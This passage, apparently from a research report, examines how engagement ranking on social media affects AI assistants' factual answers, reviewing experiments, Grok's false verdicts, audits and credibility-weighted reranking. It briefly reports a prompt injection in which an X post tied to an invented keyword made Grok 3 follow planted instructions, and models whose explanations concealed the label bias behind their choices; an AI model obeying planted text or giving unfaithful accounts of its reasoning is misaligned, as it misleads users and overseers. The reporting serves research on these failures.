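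divergence = Σ *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is a song's share of the recommendations in a world with counts, *q* is its share in the world without them, and the sum covers all 48 songs. When counts were visible but the order was random, the models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in the original Music Lab. When the songs were also sorted by count, the models' divergence was about four times that of the people.

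These multiples overstate how many choices changed, because divergence grows faster than the shift in shares. If two songs would each get half the recommendations and a count moves them to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.08. A move to 90% and 10% is twice as large, but its divergence is 0.37, about four and a half times higher.

The models were also worse than people at correcting early popularity that didn't match a song's appeal. In the human data, the songs' popularity moved closer to their independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, it moved in no consistent direction, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, the counts had less effect, which suggests that reading more candidates offers some protection.

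This experiment measures taste rather than belief, since an agent that recommends a popular song has made no factual mistake. The comparison with people is also loose, because the people listened to recordings while the models read lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues say that ruling out such differences as the explanation would require a matching experiment with people.

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, also found that a model was much more likely to react to posts with many likes and reshares. They used a small Qwen model to simulate 558 Weibo users and showed each user the counts on every post. But the counts came from the simulation and weren't assigned at random, so posts may have become popular because they already appealed to the model. A reaction to a post also doesn't show that the simulated user believed it.

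Another part of *Whose Facts Win?* comes closest to testing the effect of showing likes next to a factual claim. Schuster and colleagues attributed the two conflicting tables to different social media accounts, one with fewer than 100 followers and the other with between 1,000 and 999,999. All 13 models tended to favour the account with more followers, and they likewise tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the preference disappeared, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to a large number.

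Unlike follower counts, likes describe a post rather than an account. A direct test of their effect would be to show a model the same claim with either 12 or 12,000 likes, chosen at random, and compare how likely the model rates it to be true. In similar research on people, *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (2020) reports that how often people shared and fact-checked articles from low-credibility sources depended on how much engagement they saw next to them.

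Models may also misjudge what makes a post popular. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), models asked to write answers that would get more engagement added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. But the answers that real users engaged with most tended to be more emotional and to contain slightly less explicit reasoning. A model that makes the same assumption when reading might take 12,000 likes as a sign that a post is well supported. This is a guess, because the experiment tested how models write.

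Grok's public verdicts show no simple deference to popularity. In Wack and Warren's sample, the share of posts Grok judged true was slightly lower among the most-liked posts. But well-known falsehoods also attract more fact-checks for Grok to find, which could hide a smaller effect of popularity, and Grok may not see the like counts at all.

An assistant's explanation may not reveal whether popularity influenced its answer. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models choosing the better of two answers favoured those labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and put answers from an unknown source last. Their explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the labels. A model's reasoning log can be more informative. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 referred to the songs' popularity in every log from the worlds with counts.

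### Whether stronger models will discount popular posts

Hashemi and colleagues provide the best support for the argument that the problem will disappear as models improve. Models not designed to reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with counts in random order, and 3.2 times as far with sorted lists. GPT-5 was close to the human level with sorted lists, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

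Models that scored higher on a general test of ability also tended to diverge less. The correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 with sorted lists and −0.55 with the counts in random order, where −1 would mean that every more capable model diverged less. More capable models were less likely to be drawn into a bad start, but they did not reliably correct one.

Newer models also give some weight to a poster's record. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested seven commercial models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. They showed each model political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, together with an invented poster's account. Six of the models rated, from 0 to 100, how likely each claim was to be false, and these ratings rose by 1.3 to 7.0 points when the account had two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

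The one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed, but two false posts may not be much evidence about a third post. AlDahoul and Zaki mainly compared posters with different jobs and kept everything else about them the same, including their follower counts.

When the models saw no account information, their average accuracy on true and false claims ranged from 62% to 79%, against 50% for guessing. They had no search tool, and the researchers had turned off or limited their reasoning, so an assistant in normal use should do better. But the claims were political and already published, so the models' training data could have included them. A model would have much less information for judging an hour-old rumour about a dam.

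*Whose Facts Win?* is less encouraging, since repetition changed the preferences of every model tested, including those with over 70 billion parameters. But these models are older than the ones AlDahoul and Zaki used, and they answered without reasoning first. Running the same test on current reasoning models would show whether they have the same weakness.

Even an ideal reader is limited by what the ranker selects. In an invented example, a model starts with a 10% chance that a dam has failed, and the three most-liked posts all say that it has. If the model treats the posts as independent reports, each three times as likely if the dam has failed as if it has not, it raises the chance to 75%.

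A better model would allow for the fact that alarming posts collect likes whether or not they are true. Suppose three such posts would fill the top places 95% of the time if the dam had failed and 60% of the time if it were still standing. The posts are then weak evidence, and they raise the chance that the dam has failed only from 10% to 15%. So a strong model can avoid most of the error with no change to the ranking.

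Even if the model discounts the posts it sees, it still can't confirm for the person in Newport that the dam is standing, because the engineer's post is missing from its context and reasoning can't recover what the engineer wrote. If the context also held that post, and such a post were 20 times as likely when the dam was standing as when it had failed, the chance of failure would fall to about 1%.

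An assistant may filter out posts like the engineer's more than once. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search, 10,000 questions three times each. Within the threads it retrieved, the tool strongly favoured already prominent comments. It was also less likely to use comments written from personal experience, and "I'm at the dam and the wall is sound" is such a comment. The questions came from advice and support communities, so the pattern may differ for breaking news.

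Retrieving more posts helps only if the extra ones contain something new. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents searched a simulated web for fabricated claims. They accepted the claims about as often when shown the top ten results as when shown the top three. The researchers had kept the invented subjects out of the background pages, so the extra results were unlikely to contain a correction.

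On X, a correction may well exist further down the list, and a capable model could find it by searching again. But it would need some reason to search again, and three posts that agree give little indication that anything is missing.

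## What has been found in the answers of deployed assistants

If the argument is right, assistants that retrieve some of their sources by engagement should repeat popular falsehoods more often than they would with another ranking. Journalists and researchers have collected many false answers from assistants in everyday use, but most of those answers could have more than one cause. The table lists each kind of error with the change that would have prevented it.

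| Cause | The answer would have been right if… |
|---|---|
| Ranking | the search had put the same posts in a different order |
| Reasoning | a better model had read the same posts |
| Instructions | the developer had written a different system prompt |
| Lack of good sources | someone had already published the correct information |

Outsiders often can't tell which cause applies. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source.

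### Headlines that Grok wrote from popular posts

Popularity most directly explains a set of false headlines on X. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported in February 2025 that Grok had been writing news summaries from popular posts for a tab on X since the year before. According to one summary, the basketball player Klay Thompson had been accused of vandalizing houses in Sacramento with bricks. In basketball slang a "brick" is a badly missed shot, and the story seems to have come from a joke. Other summaries reported that Iran had hit Tel Aviv "with heavy missiles" and that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had been ejected from the government.

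Nobody had asked Grok about Thompson. The story became a headline because many people were posting about it, so popularity determined the topic as well as the posts. Reordering those posts would probably not have helped, since most people who mentioned Thompson and bricks were presumably making the same joke. A feature that took its topics from news agencies or police reports would not have included the story.

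Grok's reasoning also failed, because a reader who knew the slang would have understood the joke however many likes it had. The Tel Aviv headline, by contrast, contained no pun, so a model that had only the posts would have needed to check whether any news agency or Israeli official had reported an attack.

These headlines show what can happen when a product uses popular posts by design. Grok's answers to questions may draw on a wider range of material. CJR describes a test by Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute, who asked Grok-2 about the German election of February 2025. The great majority of the sources it cited were official websites or mainstream, nonpartisan news organizations. Adami found no pattern in the X posts it cited. Only some were popular, and only some came from accounts with a blue tick.

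This is evidence against the idea that Grok reads only what is popular, but it doesn't rule out a preference for popular posts. Testing for one would require comparing the posts Grok cited with matching posts it left out. An election also has official sources for dates, candidates and voting rules, unlike a rumour about a basketball player.

### What a search for Grok's surname found

In July 2025, xAI blamed a viral meme for a bad answer from Grok 4. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the meme, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

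The meme was popular, but xAI did not say that a ranking by likes had selected it, and other rankings might have found it too. Grok has no surname, so there was no correct answer for a search to find, and much of what people had recently written about Grok's name would have been about the meme. Sorting by newest that week could easily have returned more copies of it.

xAI's remedy was to change the instructions. A new passage in the system prompt told Grok that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" about its identity, and to avoid searching for such questions. That should stop this particular error, but it leaves the ranking unchanged for every other subject.

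The name "MechaHitler" came from an earlier failure, which xAI explained differently. After Grok posted antisemitic replies on 8 July, the company experimented with removing parts of Grok's instructions to see which ones mattered. It blamed three passages, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and another that told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these passages led Grok to echo earlier posts in the same thread, including hateful ones. The harmful text was already in the thread, so Grok didn't have to search for it.

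Willison also describes a case in which search results influenced Grok's answers for a reason other than popularity. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for posts by Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it searched for the views of xAI or Musk. Because the query named Musk as the author, likes could at most have determined which of his posts came first.

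In the other case, from February 2025, Fabian Stelzer showed that a user could post instructions on X next to an invented word that appeared nowhere else, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap". When somebody later typed that word, Grok 3 followed the instructions and wrote a haiku praising an AI tool called Glif. Any ranking would put such a post first, however few likes it had, because no other post contains the word.

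An older and more famous error may have had a similar cause. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Readers traced the advice to a joke posted on Reddit about 11 years earlier. Votes may have helped keep the joke visible, but few serious sources discuss putting glue on pizza, so its close match to an unusual question could explain its selection equally well. The model then treated the joke as advice, which was a reasoning error regardless of how the post was ranked.

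### Fake videos and photographs

During a war or disaster, many people on X ask Grok whether a post is real. DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, examined how Grok handled such requests in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (June 2025). It found about 450,000 posts by Grok from 12 to 15 June and used an OpenAI model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

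One AI-generated video that appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who uploaded it insisted it was real and tagged Grok, which contradicted him. Other users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of its replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the airport. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport.

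Grok's replies to users asking about the same video sometimes contradicted each other within a minute, which popularity alone can't explain. The searches behind the replies may have returned different posts, or the model may have evaluated the same material differently each time. Some replies also misread the video itself, giving its text as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" when the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

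The inconsistency also helps anyone who wants a particular answer. If each reply independently has a 31% chance of confirming a fake, a person who asks three times has a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation to share.

Grok's answers improved quickly once it had a good source. The earliest screenshot of the Community Note dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok was citing the note by 2:40. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few replies still called the footage real. In this case, the lack of a correction seems to have mattered more than the order of the search results. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges on X and found that Grok usually replied before a helpful note existed.

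DFRLab describes a second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, that Grok repeatedly called real. Grok cited reports from CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN as evidence. Those reports accurately described real strikes, but they did not show that this footage was authentic. A ranking by credibility would have favoured the same reports and could have led to the same mistake.

Grok did not always accept popular claims. More than four million people saw a post claiming that an Iranian general, Esmail Qaani, was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The poster had made the same claim earlier as an April Fools' joke. DFRLab checked over 170 of Grok's replies about the post, and they consistently said that Grok could not verify the claim.

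In all these cases, the user put the popular post in Grok's context by replying to it. X's feed probably helped bring people to the video, but a search ranker did not choose it for the model. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests to Grok were replies within existing threads, so people normally use it this way in public. Tests of such replies therefore show more about how Grok judges a popular post than about how its search selects one.

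Grok still had trouble with images more than a year later. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reported that Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph from President Trump's dinner for Xi Jinping authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the same photograph, and Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence. One photograph can't show whether Grok's error came from its image recognition, its instructions or posts on X that presented the picture as real.

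The same kind of error occurs in products that don't depend on X. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran screenshots from misleading videos through Google's image search tool. The AI summaries gave false information about videos that supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the Air India crash of June 2025 and other events.

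### Audits of many answers

Journalists report individual errors because they are striking, so these cases can't show how often assistants go wrong. Researchers need either a large sample of real requests or a fixed set of questions to measure that.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks that people sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two accounts. For 100 of the posts, they compared the assistants' ratings with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The humans agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so even an assistant as good as a typical fact-checker would score far below 100%.

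The two assistants gave matching ratings to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false. If each of those claims was either true or false, one assistant must have been wrong about each, so their average error rate was at least 6.8%. The real rate is probably higher, because both can make the same mistake.

Renault and colleagues also tested the versions of Grok available to developers through its programming interface (API). These agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public account did, and not significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. This suggests that part of the public account's trouble comes from how xAI set it up on X rather than from the limits of its models. That setup includes the instructions, reply length, model version and search tools, so the ranking of posts is only one possible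 reason for the gap.

The comparison with Perplexity provides little evidence that X's ranking does unusual harm. Grok cites X more than any other site, while Perplexity relies on a broader range of websites. If reading X made fact-checks much worse, Grok should have trailed Perplexity by more than three points. But the assistants use different models, and a better model could hide the effect of worse sources.

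Such errors matter because people believe the verdicts. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by these assistants changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, has tested assistants regularly since 2024. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading assistants repeated false claims in 35% of their answers about controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that the tests include neutral prompts, prompts that assume the false claim is true, and prompts that try to get around the model's safeguards. The 35% therefore overstates how often a person who asks a plain question would encounter false claims.

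The increase probably doesn't mean that the models got worse at telling true claims from false ones. Axios notes that in 2024 most assistants declined to answer many questions about news and politics, and an assistant that declines can't repeat a falsehood. The individual scores don't point to social media as the main cause either. Inflection's assistant repeated false claims most often, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%. Grok, which relies on X, did better than both.

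The average has since fallen somewhat, to just over 28% in January 2026, when NewsGuard tested 11 assistants on ten false claims (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). NewsGuard repeated the test in May with the same assistants, but only registered readers can see the results.

NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR got a more favourable result in a joint test in July 2026, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. All 15 had circulated on social media as well as on websites. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one and one that assumed it was true, and put all 30 to six assistants, including Grok.

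On average, the assistants debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the premise or sources accurately and reached the correct conclusion. NPR also checked the first page of results from four search engines, and counted a failure when every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. By that measure, the assistants failed less often than the search engines.

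It is more useful to compare assistants with search engines than with perfection, since people who give up their assistant will probably use a search engine instead. But the comparison favours the assistants less than it seems, because a person who sees a page of links might open several or none. AI summaries at the top of search results also failed more often than the links below them. Google disputed the method and said some of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context.

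Assistants that use social media less still make many other kinds of error. In a study that included the German broadcaster DW, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major factual errors in 20%. Any estimate of the harm from engagement ranking has to separate it from these other errors.

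Full Fact's audits show why the choice of questions matters. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave it misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some of these errors came before Full Fact had published an article on the subject, and a lack of good sources could explain them. Others came afterwards, when either the search did not fetch Full Fact's article or the model did not use it properly.

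Full Fact got better results with more settled questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. None of the models repeated the misinformation central to the more sensitive questions, but they kept presenting old information as current and applying the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. These subjects have official pages that an assistant can find, unlike an image that went viral an hour ago.

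### What the answers cite

If poor sources cause false answers, the two should appear together, and NPR found one sign that they do. Websites aligned with the governments behind the stories appeared more often in answers where Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a story than where it succeeded. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that assistants are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In both cases, a difficult question could explain both the poor sources and the wrong answer.

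The most detailed study of citations is *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, by Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025). They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They wrote half the prompts as someone who wanted to check the claim and half as someone who believed it. They rated the cited websites with Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that scores publishers for accuracy, and added their own categories for government sites, research, social media and known sources of disinformation.

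| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Non-credible sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Citations to social media | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Conversations citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

Social media supplied less than 5% of the citations for all four assistants, so likes and reposts had far fewer chances to influence them directly than they have with Grok, which the study did not include. A small share of bad sources can still affect many conversations when an assistant cites many sources. Only 2% of GPT-5's rated sources were non-credible, but it cited a disinformation site in 15% of its conversations.

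The task was easier because fact-checkers had already checked every claim chosen, and the two OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site in nearly nine in ten of their conversations. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly chose long-lived claims and so could not fully assess how assistants deal with new ones.

The disinformation that did get through often relied on volume. The four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, and roughly three-quarters of those had links to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Vykopal and colleagues connect this with reports that such networks try to flood AI systems with false content. A network that publishes thousands of pages can get cited even if nobody likes them, provided one page matches a question that few other sites have covered, as happened with Grok and the invented word.

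Assistants also differed in how heavily their answers relied on non-credible sources when they cited them. Qwen Chat seldom cited such sources, but in the answers where it did, they supported around 60% of the factual statements. When GPT-5 used its "thinking" mode, its share of credible sources rose from 69.8% to 85.8%, and its share of non-credible sources fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. The improvement appeared in all five topics. But the system selected this mode automatically, in only 58 of 600 conversations, and those questions may have been ones with better sources available.

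Citations are an imperfect record of the sources a model used. CJR gave Grok-3 quotations from 200 news articles and asked for the source of each. Grok identified the right article 21% of the time, and 102 of its links led to error pages. Grok-3 dates from February 2025, but a more recent study mentioned by NPR found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A list of links can therefore omit the post that led to a wrong answer or include a page the model never used.

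### When an answer becomes a source

An assistant can also repeat its own mistakes through search. It gives a false answer in public, people share it, and a later search retrieves it as if it were independent evidence. The assistant then repeats the falsehood, perhaps with a link.

The "MechaHitler" episode unfolded in about a week. Grok used the name in its replies on X, users turned it into a meme, and a newer version of Grok found the meme when it searched for its own surname. Popularity clearly contributed, since the meme would have been much harder to find if nobody had shared it.

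Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Musk's company launched in October 2025, is another route. Grok writes its articles and adds the citations. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) copied 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, and examined their citations. They found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users had shared publicly and 232 to posts by Grok's account on X. They call this "LLM auto-citogenesis", after a cartoon in which a false statement enters Wikipedia, the press repeats it, and Wikipedia then cites the press.

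Their example is the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Its opening section says that the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal affected public trust during his time in office. The cited source is a conversation that a user began by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok described the result as partly solid and partly speculative, but the sentence in the encyclopedia has no such warning. The scandal did happen, so the sentence isn't necessarily wrong, but a reader who follows the link finds only output from the same family of models and no outside evidence.

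Links to shared conversations with Grok are rare, at about one in 40,000 of the more than 40 million citations that Triedman and Mantzarlis's figures imply Grokipedia has. There is also no sign that these conversations were chosen for their popularity. The one in which a private user asked for dirt on a Belgian politician was probably a close match for the subject and not widely shared.

On X, engagement ranking should usually weaken the loop. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, checked a sample of Grok's public replies 48 hours after posting and found that half had 20 or fewer views. A search that favours popular posts would hardly ever return replies with so few views. Sorting by "Latest" or searching by meaning would be more likely to return them, which is a risk of using these alternatives to "Top".

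Grok writes so many replies that the few that become popular could still matter. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts addressed to Grok in the last week of August 2025, and over the following months it answered about 62% of such requests. At that rate, it would have written about 4.4 million replies that week, and if one in 10,000 became popular, there would be about 440 popular replies. People can also share screenshots of an answer, and the likes those receive do not appear on Grok's own post.

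A mistake by one assistant may reach others in the same way if it becomes popular. During the Israel–Iran war, a false story circulated that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 assistants about it six days after it first appeared, and six repeated it as fact. The public accounts of Grok and Perplexity on X had also called it true, with Perplexity's writing that "multiple credible reports" confirmed it. An assistant that found both posts might count them as two independent fact-checks, even though both could have relied on the same reports.

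Grok may also reduce the supply of good sources that it depends on. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on what happened to Community Notes after Grok arrived on X. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of notes, ratings, contributors and requests for notes all fell significantly below the levels Zhou and Hou had projected from the previous three months. Other changes at X could have caused the decline, and three months is a short period to forecast from. But if people ask Grok instead of writing notes, future fake videos may not get corrections like the one that improved Grok's answers about the fake airport video.

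### No test of the ranker alone

No published experiment appears to have changed only the ranker of a deployed assistant and counted the false claims in its answers. Comparing Grok with Perplexity or ChatGPT can't isolate the ranker's effect, because the assistants also differ in their models, instructions and sources.

The closest studies lack either a model or a question of fact. Chan and colleagues studied Reddit by moving 50 posts through the ten positions in a feed. They rotated each set of ten instead of shuffling it, so a post could change rank while keeping almost the same neighbours. This isolates the effect of rank well, but the readers were people choosing what looked interesting. Hashemi and colleagues did use models, but their agents could see every song title however the list was sorted, so the ranking never hid a song the way a search hides the engineer's post about the dam.

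## Weighting sources by their record for accuracy

A search system could rank posts by the trustworthiness of their sources instead of by reactions. Each source's score, called a *reliability prior*, is set before anyone examines a particular claim. With such a score, a million likes would not lift a rumour above a statement from the state emergency agency. The developer first has to score each source, which is fairly easy for large newspapers and very hard for most accounts on X.

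### Expert ratings of news sites

Several organizations rate news websites. NewsGuard gives each site up to 100 points on nine criteria, including whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. Researchers usually treat a site with fewer than 60 points as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check grades factual reporting on a ten-point scale, where higher scores are worse. It labels sites that score 7 or more "low" or "very low", according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*.

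These ratings summarize a site's habits. A newspaper with 86 points may be right far more than 86% of the time, so a ranker can use the points to compare sites but not to calculate the chance that a story is false.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings, together covering 11,520 sites. NewsGuard rated 8,178 of them, Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216, and a panel of eight professional fact-checkers only 60. The correlations between sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows some of the scores, converted to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

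| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Panel of fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

All three sets of ratings put the *New York Times* well above Breitbart, but a cut-off would exclude different sites depending on which set was used. With a cut-off of 0.60, Fox News would pass on its Ad Fontes Media score but fail on its NewsGuard score of 0.57. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, would pass easily on one set of ratings and come close to the bottom on another.

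The six sets are also less independent than they look. One of them, the Iffy index, lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check considers low in credibility, so those two are bound to agree somewhat. Lin and colleagues gave a perfect score to every site missing from the index, so the site What Does It Mean counts as reliable in that set, although the fact-checkers gave it 0.00. A developer who treated unrated sites as trustworthy would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

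Many people object that the raters are partisan. Ad Fontes Media tries to prevent this by having at least three analysts, with left, right and centre views, rate each article. Lin and colleagues combined several sets of ratings into an overall score for each site, which reduces the influence of any one organization's politics, but they warn that a bias shared by all the raters would remain. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which studies how models that read text and images judge news outlets, describes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Those ratings would probably help less with news of a flood in Nepal than with news of one in Tennessee.

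The volunteers who edit the English Wikipedia keep a list of sources, with grades from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Anyone can read the debate behind a grade. A grade can also depend on the subject and the date, which a single number for each site would not show. Editors accept articles from the technology site CNET published before October 2020, but consider it generally unreliable from November 2022, after it had begun publishing error-filled articles written by AI. They distrust Fox News on politics and science but not on every subject.

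American conservatives have accused the editors of bias, though the list also rejects left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats. A simple filter would use the list to accept or ban sources automatically, but the editors don't intend it for that.

### Sources that nobody has rated

Site ratings don't help much with social media. Lin and colleagues left YouTube and Facebook out of their analysis because the two aren't news sites. A single score for X would be useless, since the state emergency agency and the parody account would both get it. Mosleh and colleagues could include only posts that linked to a rated news site. The engineer at the dam has nothing to link to, so a ranker that relied on site ratings would have no score for her post.

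A developer can instead choose which accounts to search. xAI lets developers limit its search tool to posts from up to 20 accounts, or exclude a list of accounts, but not both in the same request. For an assistant that answers questions about floods in one county, 20 accounts would be enough to cover the weather service, the emergency agencies, the dam's owner and the local newsrooms. Once the state had corrected the false alarm in Newport, its statement would have been ranked against a handful of other posts instead of thousands. A general assistant couldn't use such a list, because its developer can't know which county will flood next.

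The list applies to every search by keyword or meaning, but not when the model fetches a whole thread. If Grok opened the thread under the weather service's warning, it could read replies from accounts that aren't on the list. This could bring a rumour or a reply from the engineer into the context.

Another way to fill the gaps is to have a language model rate the sources. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models correctly flagged the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse with sites of medium credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable and Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more balanced. Compared with NewsGuard, the models also seemed to rate outlets too high or too low depending on the outlets' politics. These models are old, and newer ones may be better judges, but no model can recognize a site's reputation if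 the site doesn't have one.

### Filtering and weighting

The simplest way to use a score is to remove every source below some threshold before the ranker runs. This treats a site just below the threshold the same as the worst site on the list. It also removes accurate text, because low-scoring sites often republish stories from good sources such as the Associated Press. The developer must also decide whether to keep unrated sources, which include both the engineer and every newly created fake news site.

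A gentler method is to keep all the candidates but let credibility affect their order. The ranker can add credibility to relevance or multiply the two:

score = relevance + β × credibility

score = similarity × reliability prior

The number β sets how much credibility counts. The second formula measures relevance by similarity, which is how close a document's meaning is to the question's. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses multiplication and gives each type of source a fixed prior.

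| Type of source | Reliability prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Report from an organization | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| Post by a user | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| Generated by AI | 0.30 |

They chose these numbers for health information by judgment, without measuring how often each type of source is right. The priors completely change the order of four invented search results about the dam, an hour after the false alarm.

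| Search result | Similarity | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's post: the dam has failed | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Engineer's post: the wall is sound | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Newspaper's report of the correction | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| State agency: the dam has not failed | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Multiplying similarity by the prior moves the agency from last place to first and the rumour from first to third. This happens because the agency's prior is 2.25 times as high, while the rumour matches the question only about 1.3 times as well. If the model reads just the top two results, it now gets two accurate reports instead of one accurate report and one false post.

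The engineer's post drops out, however. It and the rumour are both posts by users, so they have the same prior, and the ranker can't use it to tell them apart. An hour earlier, the National Weather Service's false warning would have had the full 0.90. A prior based on years of forecasts would hardly change after one false alarm, and certainly not within the hour.

A large gap between priors can also promote documents that don't answer the question. With these numbers, any government document with a similarity above about 0.44 outranks a user's post that matches the question perfectly. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them can make this worse. Suppose a government notice about road closures has a similarity of 0.20 and a user's post about the dam has 0.55. With β at 0.8 and the same priors, addition gives the notice 0.92 and the post 0.87. Multiplication gives them 0.18 and 0.22, which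 keeps the post ahead.

### A test on health documents

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their priors on 120 health documents. Ten were fakes, written to resemble answers to the test questions but containing false or misleading medical claims. The researchers labelled the fakes as AI-generated or as posts by users. They ran ten queries on subjects such as vaccine safety and drug interactions. For each query, they took the 15 most similar documents, reordered them and kept the top five.

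The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. This is surprising because the score doesn't depend on the question, and the researchers defined relevance by topic, not by source. The documents on the right topics probably came mostly from sources with high priors. The same priors could lower relevance in a collection where the best match was often a patient's own account.

The effect on the fakes was much smaller. Across the ten queries, they took 16 of the 50 places before reordering and 14 after. The number of fakes fell for four queries, stayed the same for four, and rose for two. A fake can rise because the priors also push down accurate documents. Since similarity is multiplied by the prior, a document can overtake one more similar to the query only if its prior is higher, so a fake labelled as a user's post could have passed an accurate document labelled as AI-generated.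 With only ten queries, the overall drop of two places could easily be due to chance.

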